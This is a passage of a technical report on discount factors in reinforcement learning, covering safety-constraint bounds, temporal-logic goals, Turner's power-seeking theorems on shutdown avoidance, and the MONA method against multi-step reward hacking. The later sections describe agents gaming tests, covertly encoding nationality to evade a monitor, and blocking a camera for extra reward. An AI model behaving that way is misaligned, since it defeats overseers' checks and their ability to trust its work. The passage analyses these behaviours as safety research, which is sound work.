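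This failure is harmless here because the argument uses closeness only at π̂ and π\*, and the discounted optimum, leaving at once, scores highly under both objectives. The failure matters when discounting undervalues every policy that is best for the original objective, as in the coin-flipping game, where the benefit of persisting comes only after a long time. The span bound on the loss in gain does not need the closeness premise, because it uses only the relative values of a best policy.

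Errors from several regularizers add up once they are expressed on the same scale. With a span of 3.2, four actions, γ = 0.999 and an entropy bonus at temperature 0.01, the optimal policy for the combined surrogate loses at most 0.003 per step because of the discount and 0.014 because of the bonus. Raising γ above 0.999 would reduce only the bound for the discount, which is already the smaller of the two.

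The number δ is also hard to obtain for policies represented by neural networks. Convergence proofs for these policies typically guarantee only a stationary point, where the surrogate can be far below its best value, so they provide no δ to carry over to the original objective.

### What remains after a perfect discounted solution

Yin and colleagues bound the loss in total reward when an algorithm learns from a discounted Bellman equation. Let ℓ be the average squared difference between the two sides of that equation, L the length of the longest possible episode and M a cap on the size of the estimated values. A further number, ξ, measures how much more often some policy might visit a state and action than the training data does. The average loss over starting states is at most

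$$2L\sqrt{\xi}\,\Big[\sqrt{\ell}+\sqrt{(1-\gamma)M}\;\ell^{1/4}+(1-\gamma)M\Big].$$

More training can shrink ℓ, which shrinks the first two terms. The last term does not contain ℓ, so it remains even when the algorithm solves the discounted equation perfectly.

The transfer argument explains this term. If f solves the discounted equation exactly, then

$$f(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[r-(1-\gamma)\max_{a'}f(s',a')+\max_{a'}f(s',a')\Big].$$

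This is an *undiscounted* Bellman equation with a slightly different reward. The learned policy therefore maximizes total reward in a task where each step's reward differs from the original by at most (1−γ)M. Over an episode of at most L steps, the total differs by at most ε = L(1−γ)M for any policy. Since δ = 0, the loss is at most 2L(1−γ)M. This direct argument also removes ξ, which is at least 1.

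Some of this loss can actually occur. Suppose an agent can take 0.91 immediately and end the episode, or wait 99 steps for a reward of 1. At γ = 0.999 the later reward is worth 0.906, so the agent takes the 0.91 and ends up with 0.09 less than if it had waited. With L = 100 and M = 1, the bound on the loss is 0.2. No general bound can shrink faster than in proportion to L(1−γ).

The bound on the loss can grow faster than linearly with episode length, because M can grow with length too. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, a 100-step episode has discounted values of up to 95 at γ = 0.999, and the bound is 19. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 127, which is more than the maximum total reward of 100. The theorem also needs a limit on episode length that holds for every policy, including ones nobody would use, and a time limit on episodes provides one.

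Besides changing the value of the final state, Yin and colleagues propose rewriting the rewards of stored episodes so that a higher total reward always goes with a higher discounted return. In their experiments this made learning less sensitive to γ. The method orders individual episodes correctly, but it can still rank policies wrongly in a random environment, where a policy produces a mixture of episodes. Suppose episodes with totals of 0, 1 and 2 receive discounted returns of 0, 0.1 and 2. A policy that always earns 1 then has an expected discounted return of 0.1, while one that earns 2 with probability 0.4, and otherwise nothing, has 0.8. The second policy ranks higher even though its expected total reward is 0.8, compared with 1 for the first.

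### Failures that come late

If the discounted cost can understate the true cost by up to ε, then a constraint that keeps the discounted cost below d guarantees only that the true cost is below d + ε.

Suppose the probability of a crash must stay below 0.001, and the designer enforces this by counting a crash as 1, discounted at γ = 0.99. A crash that is certain to happen at step 1,000 counts as 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, so the policy satisfies the constraint. The same is true of a certain crash at any step from 688 onwards. An algorithm that maximizes reward under this constraint has a reason to prevent early crashes, but it can satisfy the constraint by postponing other crashes instead of preventing them.

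If a task has a known last step T, a stricter limit on the discounted cost can guarantee a crash probability below d. Discounting gives every crash a weight of at least γ^T, so keeping the discounted cost below γ^T d is enough. For d = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the limit would be about 0.00000004 with γ = 0.99 and about 0.0009 with γ = 0.9999.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this approach for robots. The requirement is that the robot stays within safe limits at every step from 0 to T with probability at least 1−δ, where δ now stands for the permitted chance of failure. Let u_t be the probability of being outside the limits at step t. The learning algorithm enforces

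$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t u_t\ \le\ \frac{\delta}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t .$$

At γ = 1 this caps the expected number of unsafe steps at δ. The chance of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of them, so the requirement holds. With a discount, late unsafe steps count for less, and the chance of failure can exceed δ by up to

$$\frac{\delta\,T(1-\gamma)}{2\gamma^{T}} .$$

For a fixed T, this excess shrinks in proportion to 1−γ as γ approaches one. But the γ^T in the denominator makes it enormous when the task is much longer than the effective horizon. Mestres and colleagues also show how to restore the exact guarantee, by replacing the allowance of δ/(T+1) per step with

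$$\frac{\delta\,\gamma^{T}(1-\gamma)}{1-\gamma^{T+1}} ,$$

which amounts to capping the discounted number of unsafe steps at γ^T δ. The table applies their exact formulas to a task of 500 steps with a permitted failure probability of 0.1.

| γ | Guaranteed limit on the chance of failure | Allowance per step that restores 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.000200 |
| 0.9999 | 0.103 | 0.000195 |
| 0.999 | 0.130 | 0.000154 |
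| 0.99 | none (the bound is 3.0) | 0.0000067 |

The last row matches their training of a humanoid robot, which used γ = 0.99, ten-second episodes at 50 steps per second and the original allowance. The theorem guarantees nothing for these settings, and a tighter proof would not help, because a robot that was certain to break its limits for one step in the last two seconds of every episode would still satisfy the basic form of the constraint. Restoring the guarantee has a drawback, because an unsafe first step then counts about 150 times as heavily as it does in the requirement.

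The trained robots did much better than the theorem guarantees. Over five random seeds, a humanoid trained to walk, squat and crawl broke its limits in far fewer episodes than one trained with ordinary PPO, and earned similar reward. The method also steered a small drone around moving obstacles. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees are loose compared with the safety they achieved, and that the experiments do not meet some of the assumptions. Their program averages the discounted future cost over states from throughout the episode, whereas the theorem measures it from the start. This gives late failures more weight, which may have made the robots safer.

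The discount in their constraint is artificial. They chose γ below one because it worked better in practice. Their algorithm can also constrain the probability of failure directly, without a discount, but this tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal was too sparse.

*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (Yan, Goulart and Cannon, 2018) treats the discounted constraint as the requirement itself. It designs a controller for a system whose random disturbances have no maximum size. Every controller may then have some chance of breaking its limits at each step, and the sum of these chances over an unlimited future can be infinite. With a discount the sum is finite, and the controller can always find a plan that satisfies its updated constraint. Yan and colleagues prove that the system meets the discounted limit and state that this limit ignores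 violations in the far future. A reader could still mistake it for a limit on the lifetime probability of a violation. If the chance of a violation is 0.001 at every step, independently, the discounted sum at γ = 0.99 is 0.1, but the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is 63 per cent.

Discounting can make a policy look either safer or riskier than it is. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) defines failure as never reaching a goal and assigns a cost of 1−γ to each step before the agent reaches one. The total discounted cost is exactly 1 if the agent never reaches a goal, and 1−γ^n, rather than zero, if it reaches one at step n. The expected discounted cost is therefore never lower than the true probability of failure, so at every γ, a policy that keeps this cost within a given limit also keeps the probability of failure within that limit.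 The two become equal as γ approaches 1.

Otsubo's translation overstates the risk of failure, sometimes by a lot. An agent that always reaches the goal at step 100 never fails, but at γ = 0.99 its discounted cost is 0.63, so a limit of 0.05 would rule it out. At γ = 0.9999 the cost is 0.01 and the agent meets the limit. Because discounting gives distant events less weight, it overstates the risk when the distant event is a success and understates it when the event is a disaster.

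### A constraint that leaves no best policy

Combining a discounted objective with an undiscounted constraint can create a problem with no solution. Savas, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints*, give an example with two states. The agent must reach the second state with probability one, at the lowest discounted cost. Waiting is free and moving costs 1. If the agent moves with probability q at each step, its expected discounted cost is

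$$\frac{q}{1-\gamma(1-q)} .$$

| Chance of moving, q | Average steps until it moves | Discounted cost at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.092 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.0099 |

Every policy in the table reaches the goal eventually, and each has a lower cost than the one above it. Only an agent that never moves has a cost of zero, and it violates the constraint. So no policy is optimal at any γ below one. Without the discount, every policy that reaches the goal has a cost of 1, so moving immediately is as good as any other.

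Penalizing delay helps only if the penalty is large enough for the discount. With a penalty of 0.1 per step of waiting, postponing the move by one step changes the total penalty from 1 to 0.1 + γ, which is still lower when γ is below 0.9.

Savas and colleagues prove that nearly optimal policies always exist and give an efficient way to construct them. Their method removes every action that would reduce the chance of reaching the goal, minimizes the discounted cost, and then gives each of the other remaining actions a small probability. In the example, the closer such a policy comes to the lowest cost, the longer it delays the task, so a more accurate solution would be worse for a designer who wanted the goal reached promptly.

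Restricting the choice to deterministic policies that depend only on the current state guarantees that a best policy exists, because there are finitely many of them. In the example, the best policy is to move immediately. But in general, deciding whether any such policy both maximizes the chance of reaching the goal and keeps the cost below a given level is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

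### "Eventually" and "always"

Some goals have no natural reward, such as having a robot eventually reach a charging station or always stay out of a stairwell. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for writing such goals as formulas, with operators like "eventually", "always" and "until". The original objective is the probability that the agent's whole infinite history satisfies the formula.

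The obvious way to express "eventually reach the goal" as a discounted objective is to give a reward of 1 on arrival. Suppose a fast route reaches the goal on the next step with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a dead end. A slow route reaches it with probability 0.001 at each step and has no dead ends, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. At γ = 0.99, the fast route is worth 0.89 and the slow one 0.09. The slow route becomes the better choice only when the effective horizon exceeds about 9,000 steps, and a still slower route would need a longer horizon.

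*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that rewards and a discount factor γ chosen without knowing the transition probabilities cannot guarantee that a discounted optimum maximizes the chance of reaching a goal. In its four-state example, every such choice fails for some transition probabilities, even if the rewards depend on the entire history. The proof starts from the case where one action leads straight to the goal and the other avoids it forever. The rewards must favour the first action by some margin, and because of discounting, nearly all of that margin comes from a limited number of early steps. The proof then changes the probabilities so that the second action usually stays away from the goal during those steps but always reaches it later, while the first has a small chance of never reaching it. The early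 steps look almost the same as before, so the discounted optimum still takes the first action. A similar proof covers "always" goals.

Average reward preserves the original objective better than discounting does. If the agent earns 0 until it first reaches the goal and 1 on every step afterward, its expected long-run average reward equals the probability of reaching the goal. If the objective is that a condition always holds, the agent earns 1 per step until the first violation and 0 afterward. These rewards need one bit of memory, and Alur and colleagues show that they preserve the best policies whatever the transition probabilities are.

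For "visit the charger infinitely often", however, they prove that no single scheme of this kind, with finite memory and rewards based only on the events the formula mentions, works in all environments. Suppose, for example, that each visit gives a reward of 1. An agent that visits once every 1,000 steps satisfies the formula but averages only 0.001 per step. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of staying at the charger forever and a 50 per cent chance of never finding it averages 0.5 per step, although it has only a 50 per cent chance of satisfying the formula.

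Even a correct translation would still leave the problem of learning from limited data. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove that an algorithm can be guaranteed to find a policy that is probably close to the best, after a number of samples fixed in advance, only for formulas whose truth is always settled within a fixed number of steps. The number of samples may depend on the required accuracy and the number of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no such guarantee is possible for "always" and "eventually" goals.

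Two environments show why. In both, the agent starts in a state with two actions. In the first, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p per step, action 2 leads to a trap with the same probability, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. In the second, the actions are swapped. The agent is certain to reach the goal eventually if it always takes the right action, and never reaches it if it always takes the wrong one. Until it has seen a step that leaves the starting state, it can only guess which is which. To choose the right action with probability 0.95, it needs about 2,300 samples if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is 0.000001. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough. The objective "never enter the trap" is just as hard for the same reason.

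A discounted learner does not have this problem. At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.0001, the right action has a discounted return of only 0.0098, so a learner that picks the wrong one is still within 0.01 of the best discounted return. Its guarantee is correct, and it needs few samples because the surrogate gives almost no weight to the event that is hard to learn about. On the original objective, the same mistake lowers the probability of success from 1 to 0. The transfer argument does not apply because the best policy's value is 0.99 lower under the surrogate than under the original objective.

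Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms for LTL goals on this problem, with p ranging from 0.1 to 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90 per cent chance of a nearly optimal policy kept rising as p fell.

They describe several ways around the result, each of which gives something up:

- The designer can set a deadline. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" is learnable, because if p is 0.0001 even the right action succeeds only 1 per cent of the time, and a wrong guess costs little. If the deadline is part of the task, this sacrifices nothing.
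- The algorithm can report how close to optimal its policy is, instead of promising a level in advance. The report may turn out to be that the policy could be as bad as possible.
- The designer can supply a fact about the environment, such as the smallest transition probability. If p is at least 0.001, about 2,300 samples are enough in the example.
- The algorithm can optimize a relaxed version of the formula, with a parameter such as a discount factor, that matches the original only in the limit.

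Alur and colleagues observe that results of the last kind often prove that some value of the parameter is correct without showing how to compute it. Otsubo's later translation gives a stronger guarantee at a fixed γ, since any policy that meets its discounted limit also meets the original one. However, the proof assumes a known model, so it does not remove the need for data.

Guarantees that hold with unlimited data are still possible, and *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) aims for this kind of asymptotic optimality. If a learner keeps trying both actions in the two environments, one of them will eventually lead out of the starting state for any positive p. The learner will choose correctly from then on, but there is no way to know in advance how long that will take.

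### What a complete claim states

A complete claim that a guarantee carries over identifies the original objective and the surrogate, gives a bound relating them on a common scale, and states the assumptions behind the bound. Theorems about the behavior of optimal agents, such as those on power-seeking, need the same details because a policy is optimal only for a particular objective and discount factor.

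"The robot is 90 per cent safe" leaves all of this out. A claim based on the third row of the table would be longer:

- **Original objective:** the robot stays within its limits throughout a 500-step episode.
- **Surrogate:** a cap on the discounted number of unsafe steps, with γ = 0.999 and an allowance of 0.0002 per step.
- **Bound:** a policy that meets the cap stays within its limits with probability at least 0.87.
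- **Assumptions:** the final policy really meets the cap, after allowing for errors in measuring its cost, and the robot starts each episode and responds to its controls as it did in training.

The number is lower than 90 per cent because discounting takes off three percentage points. The claim also doesn't cover anything after step 500, so an operator who wants to run the robot for an hour needs a new calculation. An hour at 50 steps per second is 180,000 steps, and at γ = 0.999 a fall near the end would have a discounted cost too small to affect any practical limit.

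## Long-run incentives and deliberately short horizons

Many researchers who study the risks of advanced AI argue that agents with almost any goal would try to gain resources and avoid shutdown, because both help with most goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2021) formalizes part of this argument as theorems about optimal policies. Some of the theorems hold at every discount factor γ and others only for average reward, so what they imply about a trained agent depends on γ.

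### Keeping options open

Their measure of power is how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. Rewards depend only on the state. Draw a reward function R from some distribution, and let V\*_R(s,γ) be the best discounted return it allows from state s. Then

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward of the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the measure finite as γ approaches one.

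In their main example, an agent can enter a left room, a right room or a terminal state that it can never leave. Past its entrance, each room has two places. The agent can stay in either place in the right room, but in the left room it can stay in only one and must leave the other after a single step. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The terminal state then has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. Both places in the right room have a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. The place in the left room where the agent can stay has a power of nearly 2/3 when γ is close to 0, but this falls towards 7/12 as γ approaches 1 because the agent can be in the other place only every second step.

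Going right is also optimal for at least as many reward functions as going left. If a reward function makes left better than right, we can swap the reward of each state in the left room with that of its counterpart in the right room. Every plan that was available on the left then has an equally good copy on the right, so right becomes better. The swap pairs each reward function that favours left with a different one that favours right, so the first group cannot be larger. Turner and colleagues prove this at every γ for any two actions where one leads to a copy of everything the other offers, provided the agent cannot reach either region by another route. "Most" reward functions here refers to the possible rearrangements of one list of rewards among the states, and it allows a tie.

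An action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. In another of their examples, one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the second is twice as likely to be optimal. Power is an average over goals, so a large gain on a few goals can raise it.

### Why the shutdown result needs average reward

Exact copies are rare in realistic environments, so Turner and colleagues also compare where an agent can end up, ignoring what happens on the way. Agents that maximize average reward tend not to end up in any particular state if they could settle in others. A shutdown state is a single state with no way out, so such agents avoid it for most reward functions.

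The restriction to average reward matters. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or walk down a corridor of ten states and stay in any of three rooms at the end. Every state gives a reward of 0 except one, which gives −1. If the −1 is in the "off" state, walking is better. If it is in one of the ten corridor states, switching off is better at every γ between 0 and 1. If it is in one of the rooms, the agent can pick another room, so the choices tie. Under discounting, switching off is therefore better for ten placements of the −1, and walking is better for one. Under average reward, a single loss in the corridor doesn't affect the average, so those ten placements become ties, leaving one where walking is better and none where switching off is.

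In this example, no discount factor below one gives the same result as the average-reward criterion, because even a Blackwell-optimal policy avoids a one-off loss when gains are equal. When the best gain requires staying on, a high enough γ makes the agent stay on, but the threshold depends on the problem. Turner and colleagues prove that power changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to one. They leave the corresponding question about optimal actions to future work.

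### The most powerful action can change with γ

Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes a small environment in which an agent can go up, go down or stay. Going down gains more power than going up when γ is near 0, and less when γ is near 1. When γ is near 0, power depends on how many states the agent can reach in one further step. When γ = 1, it depends on where the agent can end up, and staying gains at least as much power as any move because it gives up no options.

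An invented case of the same kind shows where such a switch can fall. Going down leads to a junction with three next states, all of which lead to the same final state. Going up leads to a junction with two next states, and the agent can stay in whichever it picks. With the same random rewards as before, the powers of the two junctions are

$$\text{down: }\ \tfrac34(1-\gamma)+\tfrac12\gamma,\qquad\qquad \text{up: }\ \tfrac23 .$$

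The agent gains more power by going down when γ is below 1/3. If the lower route instead offers a new choice of three states on each of 100 steps before the final state, this threshold rises to about 0.989. An agent with γ = 0.98 would then gain more power by going down, and one with γ = 0.99 by going up.

### An agent trained with a discount

An agent trained with γ below one may therefore either have or lack the long-run incentive to avoid shutdown. Suppose the "off" state gives a reward of 0.5 per step, the corridor gives nothing and the best room gives 1 per step. Walking through a corridor of k states to reach the room is better than switching off when γ^k exceeds 0.5. At γ = 0.99, the optimal agent walks if the corridor has 68 states or fewer and switches itself off if it is longer.

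A low γ is not a safeguard either, because staying on may bring an immediate reward. If the first state of a ten-state corridor gives a reward of 1 instead of 0, the optimal agent walks down the corridor at γ = 0.4, switches itself off at γ = 0.7, and walks again at γ = 0.95.

Language-model training usually has no discount, but that alone does not make the shutdown theorem apply, because the theorem concerns average reward over unlimited time and training episodes end.

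### Objections to the theorems

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex tasks, and they give an example of how this affects power. Going left leads to a junction where half of the actions reach one outcome and half reach another. Going right leads to a junction with three outcomes, two of which each require one particular action out of 10^(10^10). The right-hand junction has more power under their definition, but an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly find only one of its outcomes, compared with both outcomes on the left.

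Turner replies to the general objection by extending the theorems from optimal agents to a wide range of "retargetable" decision procedures, which someone can redirect toward different outcomes by changing a setting, such as the reward used in training. For most settings, these procedures still tend to seek power, and the proportion rises with the amount of power at stake. The theorems no longer require optimality, but the result is still a count of possible settings, not an estimate of which ones developers will use.

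*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the theorems fall far short of showing that AI agents would disempower humanity. Power in the formal sense is only the ability to achieve goals, so even an agent that wants to save whales would seek it. Avoiding shutdown is also not the same as seeking control over people. Turner and colleagues connect the two only with a conjecture that, at γ near one, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

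Thorstad also describes a way to reverse the result by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting argument implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either replacing shutdown with Dreamland is an easy fix for the danger, or a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, and counting states was always a poor guide to its behaviour. An entropy bonus had the same weakness in the example of the room with ten identical buttons, where its effect depended on how the designer listed the actions. Defending the shutdown result as a prediction requires a reason to prefer one description of the environment over another.

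The most important objection is that the counts don't show how likely a particular agent was to have the values it has. Suppose an agent values shutdown more than any other outcome. Most rearrangements of its values would make it avoid shutdown, but Thorstad argues that this does not make its actual values a lucky accident. A person who would rather help an elderly pedestrian than rob her could not easily have had the opposite preference, and training likewise makes some values much more likely than others.

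Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They agree that designers try to specify good rewards, but reply that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The objection does show that the counts can't be read as probabilities for trained agents. But it doesn't show that training will produce agents that accept shutdown. Showing that would require evidence about training, which neither side's formal argument contains.

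### Approval in place of later reward

So far, this report has treated a short horizon as a source of error or a practical compromise. A designer who suspects that the reward is flawed can also choose a short horizon deliberately, so that the surrogate's optimum differs from the one the reward implies. The transfer argument assumes that the two objectives nearly agree, and here the designer intends them not to.

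Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply this idea to reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. Their concern is hacking that takes several steps, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting its absence. The method's full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step it maximizes only

$$r(s,a)+r^A(s,a),$$

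where r is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The optimization is equivalent to setting γ = 0, so the approval r^A takes the place of the discounted future value in the Bellman equation. The overseer should base it on a prediction, not on what actually happens after the action.

In the two-loop problem with γ = 0 and no approval, the agent goes left for an immediate reward of 1. An overseer who understands that going right leads to a reward of 2 can add an approval of 2 to that choice, and the agent then goes right. If the overseer does not foresee the later reward, the agent keeps going left. The agent then misses half of the available reward if the 2 is genuine, but going left is what the designer wants if the 2 comes from an unnoticed fault in the scoring.

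Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the best achievable value of the next state, the method gives an optimal policy. If the approval instead equals the next state's value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Unlike potential-based shaping, approval can change which policy is best, so the result depends on the overseer's judgement.

### Three experiments

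Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods used the same rewards, but ordinary reinforcement learning also gave earlier actions credit for later rewards.

In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. An automated judge scored whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote code that returned its input unchanged, while the model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten random seeds, MONA earned less of the training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

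In the second, the model summarized a loan application and then used only the summary to decide whether to accept the application. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the best possible average score without using nationality was 0.4. MONA scored roughly that. The model trained with ordinary learning scored higher by conveying nationality through the tone of the summary, which the monitor did not catch. Changing only the stated nationality sharply lowered the ordinary model's score but not MONA's.

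This does not show that the monitor taught the model to hide its reasoning. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary model still encoded nationality covertly. They suggest that the model was reluctant to mention it before training.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a grid of 16 squares where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both, for twice the reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original experiment's released data.

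| Training method | Hacked the reward | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues derived the ideal approval from a policy that already solved the task as intended, but a real overseer would not have such a policy. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer optimization horizon to perform well. A longer horizon also made hacking more likely, though even with considerable noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking.

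Heath replaced the ideal approval with one learned from examples. One classifier predicted intended behaviour, another predicted hacking, and the reward was the difference between their outputs. The best run had no hacking but behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It lasted 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

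### What MONA gives up

An agent trained this way learns long-term strategies only if the overseer can see their value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues wrote that the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and proposed it for later systems whose strategies people cannot evaluate.

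Basing approval on real outcomes would recover some of this performance but would also bring back the problem. In one version of the loan task, approval came from passing the summary to a frozen copy of the model and scoring its decision. The MONA agent then learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen copy responded to it.

The method also does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected output. The agent still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer, even if it is not useful.

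### A short training horizon and short-run aims

MONA removes one reason that training might produce long-run hacking. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA's objective gives the agent no incentive, when choosing an action, to influence later states or rewards. The result concerns the training objective, and they state that it does not guarantee how the trained model will behave.

A model can plan beyond the horizon of its training objective. Language models learn to predict one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs, and far-sighted approval is meant to teach useful long-term behaviour. A model may also acquire aims before this stage of training begins. If a model with long-run aims and one without them take the same actions during training, they receive the same rewards, so the rewards alone don't select for either one.

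An agent can also begin a long hack by accident if its first step happens to earn a high reward or approval. Shortening the horizon does not reduce this risk in a predictable way. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. They consider accidental hacks much less dangerous than planned ones, because long strategies that look good but do harm are hard to find by chance.

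In Camera Dropbox, MONA training also led to the intended behaviour when it started from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent could unlearn the hack because it kept trying it during training and was no longer rewarded for it. Training would not correct a long-run aim in this way if the aim never affected behaviour during training.
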